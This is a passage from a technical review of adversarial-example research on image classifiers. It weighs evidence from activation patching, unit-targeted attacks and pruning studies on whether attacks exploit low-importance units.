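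| Units important for | Attack succeeded | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| The true class | −33.3% | −48.3% |
| The class predicted after the attack | +32.6% | – |
| Other classes | +0.2% | −4.5% |
| No class | −0.2% | −11.7% |

In successful attacks, the units that weren't important for any class hardly changed on average. They changed more in failed attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their changes help cause errors.

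However, the averages are of signed changes, so rises and falls cancel. If half of the unimportant units rose by 50% and the other half fell by 50%, the table would show no change. Cancellation is less of a problem for the important units, because an attack should push most units for the true class down and most units for the new class up. The method is therefore biased towards finding small changes in unimportant units. It also covers only adversarially trained networks, in which Zhang and colleagues found that all units shift less.

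Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, accounted for activation size differently. For each channel of a ResNet-152, they set a threshold that only the top 5% of its values exceed across a large set of images. They then measured how much the region above the threshold changed under PGD. Multiplying a channel's activations by ten doesn't affect this measure, because the threshold grows tenfold too.

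The channels that changed most tended to be interpretable, meaning that the regions above their thresholds matched a recognisable concept such as a colour or an object. In most comparisons, they matched such concepts significantly more closely than randomly chosen channels did, and the link between change and interpretability was stronger in deep layers. When an attack made the network classify a table lamp as a "studio couch", it suppressed a lamp channel in the last layer and promoted a sofa channel. Xu and colleagues found the same two effects in the pixels, where some parts of a perturbation mainly lowered the true class's logit, others mainly raised the target's, and some did both.

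Interpretability is only an indirect sign of importance. Bau and colleagues found that the units important to many classes were also the most interpretable. This doesn't show that Xu and colleagues' most-changed channels, which also tended to be interpretable, are important, because two measures that each correlate with interpretability need not correlate with each other. The threshold also makes the measure miss changes in the least active units. If a channel is at zero in more than 95% of positions, its threshold is zero. The formula counts values equal to the threshold as active, so the whole map counts as active both before and after the attack, and the measured change is zero however much the unit's activations change.

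Xu and colleagues also masked ten interpretable channels with large changes in the last convolutional layer, which has 2,048 channels.

| Masked channels | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 41.7% | 15.7% |
| Ten random | 77.0% | 40.5% | 14.3% |
| Ten with large changes | 75.9% | 60.1% | 33.6% |

This seems to fit the suspicion better. Removing the ten channels lowered clean accuracy by only 2.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by about 18. But the channels still mattered about twice as much on ordinary images as ten random channels did, and a small overall loss can include large losses on single classes.

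The attack was also mild. This network still got 41.7% of images right after ten steps, whereas the ordinarily trained ImageNet network in Zhang and colleagues' experiments got none right under PGD at 8/255. Accuracy was still falling between 50 and 100 steps. Xu and colleagues call the result preliminary and don't state whether they designed the attack for the masked network.

### What a direct test would need

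A direct test would measure the relative shift of units under attack and the effect of ablating those same units on clean inputs, all within one layer of one network. It should measure the effect of ablation on accuracy for each class as well as overall. It should also ablate groups of units with similar activity, because a unit can seem unimportant when others compensate for its loss.

Researchers could measure a unit's shift as the average absolute change in its activation under attack, divided by how much that activation normally varies between ordinary images. Using absolute changes keeps increases and decreases from cancelling out, and dividing by the normal variation makes the result independent of the unit's scale. Dividing by the activation on one image would be less stable, because that activation may be close to zero. Units that are idle on every ordinary image have no variation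 to divide by, so researchers would need to count separately how many of them switch on under attack.

Random noise of the same size would be a useful control. If low-importance units also had larger relative shifts under noise, they would be unstable in general, and the attack would not be exploiting them in particular. The attack should be iterative, and the comparison should include both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks.

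Measuring units' importance and their shifts under attack takes little computing. Kulkarni and Weng removed each of 512 units in turn and measured the effect on every class in about 28 minutes on one graphics card. Measuring the shifts only requires running the network on pairs of ordinary and attacked images.

Even if less important units clearly had larger relative shifts, those shifts might not cause the error. The size of a shift can be a poor guide to its effect. In experiments on models that control robots, Dai, Wang and colleagues (*SteerTrace*, 2026) cancelled most of the attack's effect by removing a part of the internal shift that held only 11% to 18% of its energy, or total squared size.

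## Which units carry an attack through to a wrong answer?

Researchers can test which shifts cause the error by changing only a few chosen units and checking whether the answer changes.

Researchers test which units carry an attack through to a wrong answer with activation patching, which means running the network on the ordinary and attacked versions of an image and copying activations from one run into the other. They can insert the chosen units' adversarial activations into the ordinary run, or restore the units' ordinary activations in the attacked run. The two tests can give different results, as units A, B and C from the first example show. In that example, the ordinary margin was 3.0, and the attack lowered it to −0.7.

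| Units changed | Margin after inserting adversarial activations into the ordinary run | Margin after restoring ordinary activations in the attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | −0.8 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| B and C | −0.8 | 3.1 |

Inserting the shift in B or C alone leaves the answer correct, so neither shift is enough to cause the error. Restoring either unit corrects the answer, so both shifts are necessary. Changing A alone affects neither the clean answer nor the attacked one. Restoring a unit differs from ablating it. Zeroing B during the attack would remove the support it still gives the true class and lower the margin to −6.7.

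### Inserting an attack into a few channels

In *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations*, Coppola and Lee inserted adversarial activations into the first convolutional layer of three ordinarily trained networks. They used only images that the intact network classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Most of the experiments used adversarial images generated with Auto-PGD, an improved version of PGD included in AutoAttack.

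The first layer of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-20 has 16 channels. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, replacing a single channel lowered accuracy by at most 19 points. Replacing the worst set of three lowered it by 98 points, far more than three times the largest single-channel drop, though most of the 560 possible sets of three had little effect. This would make sense if each channel uses up part of the margin, because the answer changes only when the margin runs out.

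In the other two networks, it took more channels to cause a large drop in accuracy. In an EfficientNetV2 trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, replacing the worst sets of four channels out of 32 lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. In a small network that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, it took seven of 16 channels to lower accuracy by more than 70 points. The ranking of the channels stayed fairly stable in all three networks as the researchers replaced more channels at once.

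Coppola and Lee repeated the CIFAR-10 test with the Carlini–Wagner attack and with HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the network's answers. With these attacks, accuracy collapsed only when Coppola and Lee replaced almost all the channels. Yet the sets of channels ranked in nearly the same order by their effect on the logits under all three attacks. Accuracy probably differed because Carlini–Wagner and HopSkipJump search for the smallest change that flips the answer. Their images are barely misclassified, so leaving out part of the shift can restore the correct answer. Auto-PGD keeps raising the loss within the limit, which leaves the network further from the correct answer.

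Channels whose filters had larger weights tended to do more damage. Coppola and Lee suggest that large weights amplify the disturbance. If weight size is a guide to importance, as some pruning methods assume, the most harmful channels tended to be the important ones.

Amplification can't be the whole explanation, though. The standard versions of ResNet-20 and EfficientNetV2 apply batch normalisation after the first convolution, which divides each channel's output by its usual spread. Multiplying a kernel's weights by ten therefore has almost no effect on later layers. The attack's effect on those layers depends on how strongly the channel responds to the adversarial pattern compared with ordinary images.

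The study tested only first layers. It also didn't ablate the channels on ordinary images, so it can't show whether the most harmful channels had large or small ablation effects. Mixing channels from two runs creates combinations that no real image would produce, and these could cause some errors on their own. Inserting equally large shifts from random noise would be a useful control.

### Restoring ordinary activations

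In *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, Rathi and Yu attacked 256 ImageNet photographs with ten-step PGD, aiming for a random wrong class each time. The attacks fooled GoogLeNet, a 22-layer convolutional network, on all of them. Rathi and Yu then restored the original activation of one channel at a time, in every convolutional layer, and measured how much of the lost gap between the true-class and target-class logits each channel recovered.

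Restoring the best channel for each image recovered about 20% of the lost gap on average. Most channels recovered almost nothing, with an average of 0.2% in the one image the report plots. Restoring small groups of connected channels, usually two or three, recovered 26%. Rathi and Yu conclude that a single channel or a small group is responsible for each error. That seems too strong, since about three-quarters of the gap remained even after they restored a group.

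The best channel also varied with both the photograph and the target class. There were 184 different best channels across the 256 images. When the researchers attacked one photograph towards 256 different classes, they found 54 different best channels, and when they attacked 256 photographs towards one class, they found 87. A channel could therefore matter a great deal for a few classes and still have little effect on overall accuracy when ablated.

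Of the 256 best channels, 254 were in the 32nd convolutional layer or later. This can be consistent with the damage that Coppola and Lee caused through first layers, because the two tests measure different things. If several early channels can each pass on enough of the attack, inserting a few of them causes errors, while restoring only one does little because the others still carry the attack.

The largest effects from restoring a small share of units come from the robot-control models that Dai and colleagues studied in 2026. They estimated each unit's contribution by multiplying its shift by its influence on the robot's action. Restoring the 1,024 units with the highest estimates, 0.36% of those in the layers they examined, removed 72% to 96% of the attack's effect in six models, while restoring 1,024 random units removed at most 4%. In every model, restoring the units with the largest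 shifts removed far less than restoring those with the highest estimates.

The same small set of units worked across many tasks, unlike the channels in GoogLeNet. This may be because the robot attack added one fixed pattern to every image. The comparison with the most-shifted units shows why a correlation between shift and contribution, like the one Zhang and colleagues found, can't replace a causal test.

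Two studies of ordinary noise also found that the parts of a network that shift most are not necessarily the ones that cause the errors. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) studied speckle, a grainy form of image noise, and found that restoring only the 36 units that responded most selectively to it didn't improve the model's reconstruction of the image. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, gave language models text with typos and similar errors, and compared whole layers. In the two models where patching was most reliable, restoring a layer tended to help less the more that layer had shifted, with rank correlations of −0.72 to −0.88. Neighbouring layers behave alike, so each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent observations.

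### Attacks aimed at single units

Suri and Evans started from the network's output instead of from a particular attack. For a unit in the layer before the logits, their measure, the smallest change that flips the answer, is

Δᵢ = m / |vᵢ|

with m and vᵢ as in the earlier formula for the margin. If there are several rival classes, the smallest result counts.

The formula doesn't include the unit's activation, so an idle unit ranks as high as an active one with a weight of the same size. In the earlier example with units P, Q and R, where the margin was 1.99, P needs a change of 2.0, Q needs 2.5 and R needs 99.5. Q is therefore almost as influential as P, although ablating it on the ordinary image has no effect. The formula also doesn't account for whether any image could produce the required change. For example, a ReLU unit with an activation of 0.5 can't fall by 2.0.

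Suri and Evans attacked through a chosen unit by first calculating the output the network would give if only that unit changed by the required amount. They then searched within the perturbation limit for an image that produced a similar output. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, with a limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. For the columns with 4 and 16 units, they targeted each unit separately and counted a success if any attack worked.

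| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD | One unit | Four units | 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 93.0% | 99.9% | 34.1% | 74.9% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 78.3% | 50.7% | 15.7% | 33.2% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10, penalty on influential units | 92.9% | 49.5% | 27.4% | 56.9% | 66.9% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 76.1% | 99.9% | 98.1% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 62.4% | 62.3% | 31.9% | 44.4% | 48.6% |

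Targeting one influential unit was nearly as effective as full PGD on the ordinarily trained ImageNet network, but much less effective on the other networks. These results don't show that one unit caused the errors, because the attack can also change every other unit, in any combination that produces the desired output. Targeting 16 units also gives the attacker 16 attempts with different goals, which would help even if the units were chosen arbitrarily.

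This also helps explain why attacks aimed at units that hardly vary on ordinary images sometimes succeeded. The search compares the network's output with the target output, so an attack can succeed without the targeted unit reaching the required value if other units change the output enough.

Suri and Evans tried to use these findings as a defence by training the network with a penalty on influential units, so that it would not rely heavily on any one unit. PGD succeeded against it 49.5% of the time, slightly less often than against the adversarially trained network. But attacks aimed at 16 units succeeded 66.9% of the time, so PGD had evidently missed many adversarial examples and its result overstated the network's robustness. Under the 16-unit attack, this network was less robust than the adversarially trained one.

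#### Their pruning test

Suri and Evans pruned the most influential units, hoping to improve robustness. Removing the top 20% lowered clean accuracy by 9 points and robust accuracy by 3. They found no amount of pruning that improved robustness while keeping the network usable as a classifier.

In their other test, removing the least influential half of the units changed almost nothing. This is evidence against the idea that many weak units in this layer together create a serious weakness, because removing about 250 of them should then have made the network more robust. The loss from removing the top 20% is harder to interpret for idle units, because that group would include any units like Q as well as units like B, which the network needs. Removing the B-like units could hide a benefit from removing the Q-like ones. A better test would remove only units with a large weight and little activity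 on ordinary images.

### Idle for planes but active for cars

One unit in a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 shows why an idle unit may still matter. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, examined the 512 units in the network's last convolutional layer under seven-step PGD at 8/255. They measured each unit's support for a class as its activation multiplied by its weight in that class's logit.

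When an attack made the network classify a plane as a car, unit 476 accounted for the largest drop in support for "plane" and unit 214 for the largest rise in support for "car". Before the attack, unit 476 responded to the plane's wheels and tail, and unit 214 was inactive. The attack made unit 476 inactive and caused unit 214 to respond to the plane's wheels. The roles reversed when an attack made the network classify a car as a plane. Unit 214, which responds to wheels on ordinary cars, became inactive, and unit 476 became active.

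The network seems to use unit 214 to recognise cars, but a count based only on planes, like the one-class counts by Bai and colleagues, would make it look like a rarely used channel that the attack had switched on. The example supports the view that attacks imitate another class, though it comes from a few selected images and the researchers didn't ablate the unit to measure its importance.

The researchers also found that 95 of the 512 units captured nothing from the ordinary plane image, and they excluded these "dead" units from further analysis. These would be the first place to look for idle units that attacks exploit. Unit 214 was inactive on the same image, so it was probably one of the 95.

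When an attack made the network mistake a cat for a dog, another unit, 403, switched from responding to the cat's face to responding to its feet. This switch had little effect on the answer, because the network averages each feature map before calculating the logits, and the unit's contribution after averaging was similar before and after the attack. Li, Wang and colleagues, however, see the switch as part of how the attack misled the network.

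### Are the same units important on ordinary images?

Most of these studies identify units that carry an attack without measuring how important those units are on ordinary images. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, compared the two. They calculated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, removing a filter by fixing its output at its average on ordinary images. One set of values measured each filter's contribution to clean accuracy. The other measured its contribution to

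attack success − clean accuracy

under PGD at 16/255, where success meant making the network choose a randomly selected class.

The rank correlation between the two sets of values was 0.3. Ghorbani and Zou interpret this low correlation as a sign that filters interact differently on ordinary and adversarial images. But the second measure subtracts clean accuracy, which lowers the scores of filters that matter for clean accuracy. A positive correlation despite this subtraction suggests that filters important for ordinary images also tend to help the attack. Part of the link may arise because an attack can only make a network choose a target class that the network can recognise. Removing filters needed for recognition would then lower attack success even if those filters were not a weak point.

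Ghorbani and Zou then removed the 16 filters with the highest scores on the second measure. The attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 74% to 67%. A new attack designed for the reduced network still worked, so the original attack depended on these filters, but other attacks can cause errors without them.

Removing the filters that carried the attack lowered clean accuracy by seven points. Removing the ten filters that contributed most to clean accuracy lowered it from 74% to 38%, while removing 20 random filters had no effect. As a group, the filters that carried the attack were therefore less important than the top ten but more important than random filters, which goes against the suspicion that attacks mainly exploit low-importance units.

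This search was also well suited to finding a unit like Q. If a filter is idle on ordinary images but helps an attack, fixing it at its ordinary average would stop it from helping the attack without affecting clean accuracy, so the filter would score highly. If all 16 filters had been like Q, removing them should have barely reduced accuracy. But a few important filters could account for the whole seven-point loss, and some of the others could still be idle on ordinary images.

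The first-layer channels that Coppola and Lee tested were unlikely to be idle, because such channels usually detect simple patterns such as edges and colours, which occur in almost every image. The other causal tests are more likely to have involved idle units. Dai and colleagues' method can detect units that switch on during an attack, because it measures their influence in the attacked run, but the researchers didn't check whether the 1,024 chosen units were active or important on ordinary inputs. Ablating those units on ordinary inputs, and removing the 16 Inception-v3 filters one at a time, would show how many of the units that carried these attacks were otherwise unnecessary.

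## Does removing units make a network more robust?

When Ghorbani and Zou removed the 16 filters that an attack on Inception-v3 relied on, a new attack on the reduced network still worked. Pruning studies are similar experiments on a larger scale, often removing most of a network. If low-importance units are more vulnerable, removing them should raise accuracy under new attacks on the pruned network without lowering clean accuracy. It should also improve robustness more than removing the same number of units at random.

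Few pruning studies directly test whether removing low-importance units makes a network more robust. Those that do delete the units that matter least on ordinary images. Others delete the units that shift most under attack, or those that contribute least to accuracy on adversarial images. A robustness gain from these other methods is evidence that low-importance units are more vulnerable only if the deleted units were also unimportant on ordinary images.

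Many studies also delete individual weights rather than whole units. A unit with 1,000 incoming weights still has 100 after losing 90% of them, so an attack can still shift it. Deleting weights can also improve robustness for a reason unrelated to unimportant units. The largest possible shift in a first-layer unit is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of its weights, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' calculation. If the weights follow a bell curve around zero, the half closest to zero make up about 20% of that sum, so deleting them reduces the largest possible shift by about 20%.

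### Early gains

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, saw this effect in linear classifiers for handwritten digits. They repeatedly deleted the smallest third of the remaining weights and retrained the classifier each time. Accuracy rose under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that limits the change to each pixel. But attacks that minimise the straight-line distance between the original and altered images needed slightly smaller changes than before. The bell-curve calculation predicts little benefit against such attacks, because their effect depends on the squares of the weights, and the smaller half of the weights contributes only about 7% of the sum of squares.

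In networks with hidden layers, moderate pruning improved robustness to both kinds of attack, and extreme pruning reduced it. The researchers tested two small MNIST networks, a VGG-style network and a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. They used FGSM, a randomised version of it, the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool (which searches for a small change that crosses the boundary between classes), but not PGD.

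Two heavily pruned MNIST networks show how much the verdict can depend on the attack.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy under FGSM | Average change DeepFool needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

Pruning made LeNet-300-100 look more robust under FGSM but less robust under DeepFool. The attacks measure distance differently, so both results could be correct, but the FGSM result alone would have been misleading.

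Guo and colleagues also trained LeNet-300-100 with a penalty on the size of its weights, which left more units at zero. When the share of inactive units in the last hidden layer rose from 45% to 76%, accuracy under FGSM rose from 28.6% to 39.9%. With 95% of units inactive, it fell to 21.0%. Clean accuracy stayed near 98% throughout. The initial improvement suggests that inactive units are not a major weakness, but the penalty also shrinks the weights that pass on an attack, and FGSM rarely activates inactive units.

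The paper's theorem for deeper networks provides less support than it seems to. It bounds how steeply the difference between two logits can change with the input, and shows that this bound falls on average as more randomly chosen weights are removed. In the proof, the improvement comes from the chance that the deletions deactivate every unit in the last hidden layer. Such a network gives the same output for every image, so no attack can change its output, but it's useless as a classifier. The theorem also doesn't account for the margin, which pruning can shrink.

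### The ResNet-56 study

*On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness* (Jordao and Pedrini, 2021) tested the removal of whole filters, so its setup is closer to the one in the prediction. Jordao and Pedrini removed the least important 10% of filters from a CIFAR-10 ResNet-56, then retrained the remaining network on ordinary images for 200 passes through the data. Accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 rose from 21.60% to 25.28%, and clean accuracy rose by 0.60 points.

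The paper's other experiments suggest a different cause for this result, although it looks like the predicted one. Five ways of choosing which filters to remove gave similar gains, from 3.00 to 4.29 points. One of them, HRank, removes filters whose feature maps have low matrix rank, a measure of how much independent structure a map contains. If a filter outputs zero on every ordinary image, its feature maps have rank zero, so HRank should remove idle units first. HRank's gain was 3.18 points, less than the 3.75 points from removing filters with small weights. The paper reports no comparison with randomly chosen filters.

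Jordao and Pedrini also trained networks with the same shape as the pruned network from scratch, using new random weights. Two versions that differed in training length gained 3.64 and 1.64 points over the original network, compared with 3.68 points from pruning and fine-tuning (retraining the weights that remain). Training from scratch doesn't remove weak points from an existing network, so these gains must come from the network's shape, its training or chance.

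In another test, the researchers removed one filter at a time without retraining. For about 80% of the filters, removal raised accuracy under FGSM and lowered clean accuracy by at most one point. When they allowed no loss of clean accuracy, the share fell to about 8%. But they counted any gain, however small, and an effect shared by 80% of the filters doesn't identify the unimportant ones.

The gain also varied between architectures. Filter pruning raised accuracy under FGSM by only 0.64 points in MobileNetV2 and lowered it by 2.21 points in VGG-16. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, call the study's evaluation potentially unreliable because it relied on single-step FGSM. Zhang and colleagues had found that PGD at 8/255 left an ordinarily trained VGG-16 with 0.1% accuracy, so a score of 25% under FGSM is weak evidence of resistance to stronger attacks.

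#### Attacks on the wrong network

Jordao and Pedrini also measured what happens when the attacker doesn't know about the pruning. The rows of this table show which network the attacker used to create the images.

| Images made on | Accuracy of the original ResNet-56 | Accuracy of the pruned ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.60% | 32.73% |
| Pruned | 33.91% | 25.28% |

Adversarial images lose some of their effect on a different network, even a closely related one, and this would happen whichever filters the researchers removed. If they had tested the pruned network on images made for the original, pruning would have seemed to add 11 points instead of less than four. The original network does just as well on images made for the pruned one.

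### Do stronger attacks confirm the gains?

Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021), in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, ran a stricter test, attacking each pruned network directly with 40 steps of PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and an attack that changes as few pixels as possible. They compared nine pruning methods, three of them random, that remove weights or larger structures, and they retrained the network each time they halved it. The table shows results for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on Imagenette after they removed its smallest weights.

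| Weights kept | Clean accuracy | PGD at 0.25/255 | PGD at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85.57% | 68.52% | 34.77% |
| 1/2 | 86.21% | 69.53% | 37.73% |
| 1/4 | 86.58% | 69.53% | 34.69% |
| 1/8 | 86.82% | 67.89% | 25.78% |
| 1/16 | 86.01% | 62.66% | 15.78% |

Removing half the weights seems to help slightly, but the experiment used only 256 test images and averaged five runs, so a gain of three points could easily be chance. The loss at the bottom of the table is much larger: with a sixteenth of its weights, the network was slightly more accurate on ordinary images, but its accuracy at 1/255 had fallen by more than half. The deleted weights were unnecessary for clean accuracy but useful for robustness, which is the opposite of the prediction.

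Merkle and colleagues suggest that the least important parts of a network may contain more than their share of "blind spots", inputs unlike anything in the training data. One result partly fits the similar idea that unimportant units are weak points. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, removing filters with small weights worked better than removing random ones when the pruning was moderate, but random removal worked better when it was heavier.

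The heavier removals are a poor test of importance, however, because small weights evidently didn't identify the least important filters. After a 16-fold reduction, clean accuracy was 80.35% in networks with filters removed at random, compared with 76.91% in those with the smallest-weight filters removed from each layer.

Removing units lowers a network's capacity, which makes the results harder to interpret. A smaller network may overfit less, which could produce a gain unrelated to weak points. It may also be unable to represent the more complicated class boundaries that robustness requires, which could hide a real benefit from deleting weak points. This limitation should matter least when pruning is mild, but the gains there were small too.

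### Pruning by vulnerability

In *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020) aim to delete the most vulnerable features, regardless of their importance. They define a feature's vulnerability as its average absolute shift, the same quantity that Zhang and colleagues measured.

Their method gives each unit or filter a mask that keeps or deletes it, and learns the probability of keeping it. The method is designed to favor few active units, which pushes these probabilities down, and it deletes units whose probability becomes very small. At each training step, it creates adversarial images with PGD. It adjusts the masks to lower the loss on those images, and the weights to lower the usual adversarial training loss plus a penalty on the network's average vulnerability.

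The masks keep or remove each unit based on its effect on the loss under attack, not on how much it shifts. A unit that shifts a lot can therefore stay if removing it would raise that loss, even though the paper describes the method as removing highly vulnerable features.

The table shows results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 under a 40-step PGD attack, with perturbations limited to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 7.7/255).

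| Training | Units removed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 92.76% | 13.79% | 0.077 |
| Ordinary, with learned masks | 75.9% | 92.91% | 14.30% | 0.037 |
| Adversarial | 0% | 87.50% | 49.85% | 0.050 |
| Adversarial, starting from a trained network | 0% | 87.50% | 52.25% | 0.041 |
| Full method | 76.5% | 88.18% | 56.21% | 0.019 |

The second row comes closest to directly testing the suspicion. Its masks come from ordinary images, so they remove units that the network doesn't need for clean accuracy. Removing three-quarters of the units halved the average shift but improved accuracy under attack by only half a point, which is within the variation between runs.

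The halving is also partly automatic, because a deleted unit has a shift of zero. If the average includes these zeros, as the paper implies, the surviving units in the second row shift by about 0.154 on average, twice the original average. In the full method, the surviving units shift by about 0.081, also about twice the average in the comparable unpruned network. These estimates ignore differences between layers, and retraining could have increased the surviving units' shifts. But the estimates provide no evidence that the method mainly removed the units that shifted most.

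It is harder to tell whether the removed units were unimportant. The full method had slightly higher clean accuracy than the adversarially trained networks, so a network can do without that many units once it has adapted. But the researchers didn't ablate the units before training the masks, so they can't tell which ones the original network relied on.

In one comparison, the researchers chose masks on ordinary images, froze them and then trained the pruned network adversarially. This improved robustness only marginally over adversarial training alone and lowered clean accuracy. The full method did much better, so choosing units by their effect under attack probably matters. The full method also includes the penalty on shifts, but that seems to contribute less. Adding the penalty to adversarial training without masks cut the average shift from 0.050 to 0.024 and raised accuracy under PGD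 by 1.7 points. Using masks without the penalty produced a similar average shift, 0.022, but raised accuracy by 5.8 points, so a smaller shift can't explain most of the benefit.

#### Was the attack strong enough?

The full method scores 6.4 points higher than adversarial training, but it starts from a trained network. It scores four points higher than adversarial training that also starts from a trained network. A version with another type of mask scored 53.41%, only about one point higher than that baseline.

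The ordinary network's score of 13.79% is also suspicious, since Zhang and colleagues' PGD left a similar network with almost no accuracy. When Madaan and colleagues increased their attack to 1,000 steps, the network still scored 13.68%. Extra steps can't help if very large logits have made the gradients round to zero. The networks differ in their details, so this may not be the explanation, but PGD seems to have missed many adversarial images. The paper's main results don't include an AutoAttack test, and the later benchmark by Piras and colleagues doesn't cover the method.

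### Pruning by robust loss

Most later work has tried to shrink robust networks while keeping them robust. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives each weight a score that starts in proportion to the weight's size. It runs the network with only the highest-scoring weights switched on and trains all the scores to lower the loss on adversarial images. It then deletes the low-scoring weights and fine-tunes the rest.

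In an adversarially trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, deleting 90% of the weights with HYDRA lowered accuracy under PGD from 51.9% to 49.5%. Deleting the smallest 90% lowered it to 47.7%. HYDRA also removed most of the very small weights, but it kept some small ones and deleted some large ones. Removing whole filters reduced robust accuracy more. Deleting half of them lowered it from 51% to 38.0% with HYDRA, and to 34.7% when the filters with the smallest weights were deleted.

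One of their results seems to strongly support the suspicion. They took an ordinarily trained VGG-16 with 0% accuracy under PGD and deleted half its weights without fine-tuning the rest. Its accuracy rose to 43.5%.

Retraining can't account for this, since the remaining weights never changed. But the search for which weights to delete was a form of adversarial training that adjusted millions of on–off switches instead of the weights' values. Such a search can create robustness even in an untrained network. In the benchmark by Piras and colleagues, a VGG-16 with random weights reached 75.81% clean accuracy and 26.99% accuracy under AutoAttack after a search deleted 90% of its weights. Before the search, there was no working classifier for any of those weights to be important to. The 43.5% result therefore shows that a fragile network can contain a robust one, but not that the deleted half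 contained the weak points.

#### Retesting with AutoAttack

Piras and colleagues tested 11 published implementations under the same conditions, using AutoAttack at 8/255. For methods that had earlier results, accuracy was 1.7 to 6.4 points lower than the original papers had reported under PGD, though some of the networks being compared had been pruned by different amounts. An overestimate of that size could account for many of the gains reported in this literature.

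Five of the methods start from a fully trained robust network, and the benchmark includes that network's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, these methods produced 48 pruned networks, and only one was more robust than the network it started from. HYDRA reduced a VGG-16 to a tenth of its weights, and its accuracy on adversarial inputs rose from 42.78% to 43.81%.

The results for SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs, are less one-sided. Nine of 35 pruned networks were more robust than the networks they started from. When a method called HARP removed 75% of a ResNet-18's filters, its robust accuracy rose from 42.08% to 46.80% and its clean accuracy rose from 90.70% to 92.07%. This is what we would expect if low-importance units were more vulnerable. However, the pruned network had an extra round of training, and HARP chose the filters by robust loss. Piras and colleagues also had trouble training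 some methods on SVHN and based their conclusions mainly on CIFAR-10.

More recent tests again separate clean accuracy from robustness. In *S2AP*, Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that a small change in HYDRA's scores can change which weights survive pruning. Their method looks for scores that keep the robust loss low even after such a change. On CIFAR-10, it usually improved accuracy under AutoAttack, by up to about 1.3 points. Their results for the original HYDRA, which they used to prune an adversarially trained ResNet-18 to four levels, are more informative here.

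| Weights removed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80.73% | 47.55% |
| 90% | 80.85% | 46.76% |
| 95% | 80.83% | 42.95% |
| 99% | 80.51% | 36.10% |

Increasing pruning from 80% to 99% barely changed clean accuracy but lowered robustness by 11 points. Merkle and colleagues found the same pattern in an ordinarily trained network, and this result extends it to a stronger attack at the usual limit. The pattern isn't universal, since HYDRA's clean accuracy also fell with heavier pruning in the 2024 benchmark.

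*S2AP* extends these tests to a small vision transformer. Using HYDRA to remove 50% of its weights instead of 20% lowered clean accuracy from 63.93% to 63.02% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 26.45% to 24.71%. These drops are small, but there is no sign that removing more weights helps.

### How much does fine-tuning contribute?

The 2025 tests measured accuracy under AutoAttack before and after fine-tuning, which helps separate the effect of deletion from that of retraining. The table shows CIFAR-10 networks pruned with the original HARP method.

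| Network | Weights removed | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80% | 48.88% | 48.86% |
| ResNet-18 | 99% | 40.99% | 42.24% |
| VGG-16 | 80% | 41.93% | 45.20% |
| VGG-16 | 99% | 24.22% | 41.38% |

Fine-tuning made almost no difference to the ResNet-18 with 80% of its weights removed, but added 17 points to the most heavily pruned VGG-16. Because its effect varies this much, no standard correction can remove it from older results. A study would have to test the pruned network before fine-tuning, or give an unpruned copy the same extra training.

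### What pruning can and can't rule out

Finding no gain in robustness after pruning is more informative than finding one, because a gain can come from retraining, lower capacity or a weak attack. If low-importance parts were a serious weakness as a group, deleting most of them should have clearly improved robustness to strong attacks in some experiments, even if lower capacity hid part of the benefit. The improvements on SVHN are the best candidates, but those experiments lack the controls needed to show that removing unimportant units caused them. Suri and Evans deleted the least influential units without retraining and also found no benefit.

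Evidence on network size also suggests that the units a network can do without are not a net weakness. Casper and colleagues found that wider networks have more of these units, so if the units were a net weakness, wider networks should be harder to defend. However, Sehwag and colleagues cite work showing that adversarial training needs larger networks.

Pruning results provide much less evidence about rare units like Q, which are idle on ordinary images but have large outgoing weights. Methods that delete small weights tend to keep such units, and methods based on robust loss don't record whether the units they delete were idle. Even if a method removed all of them, it would also have removed many units that help the network resist attacks, so the average result could hide any benefit.

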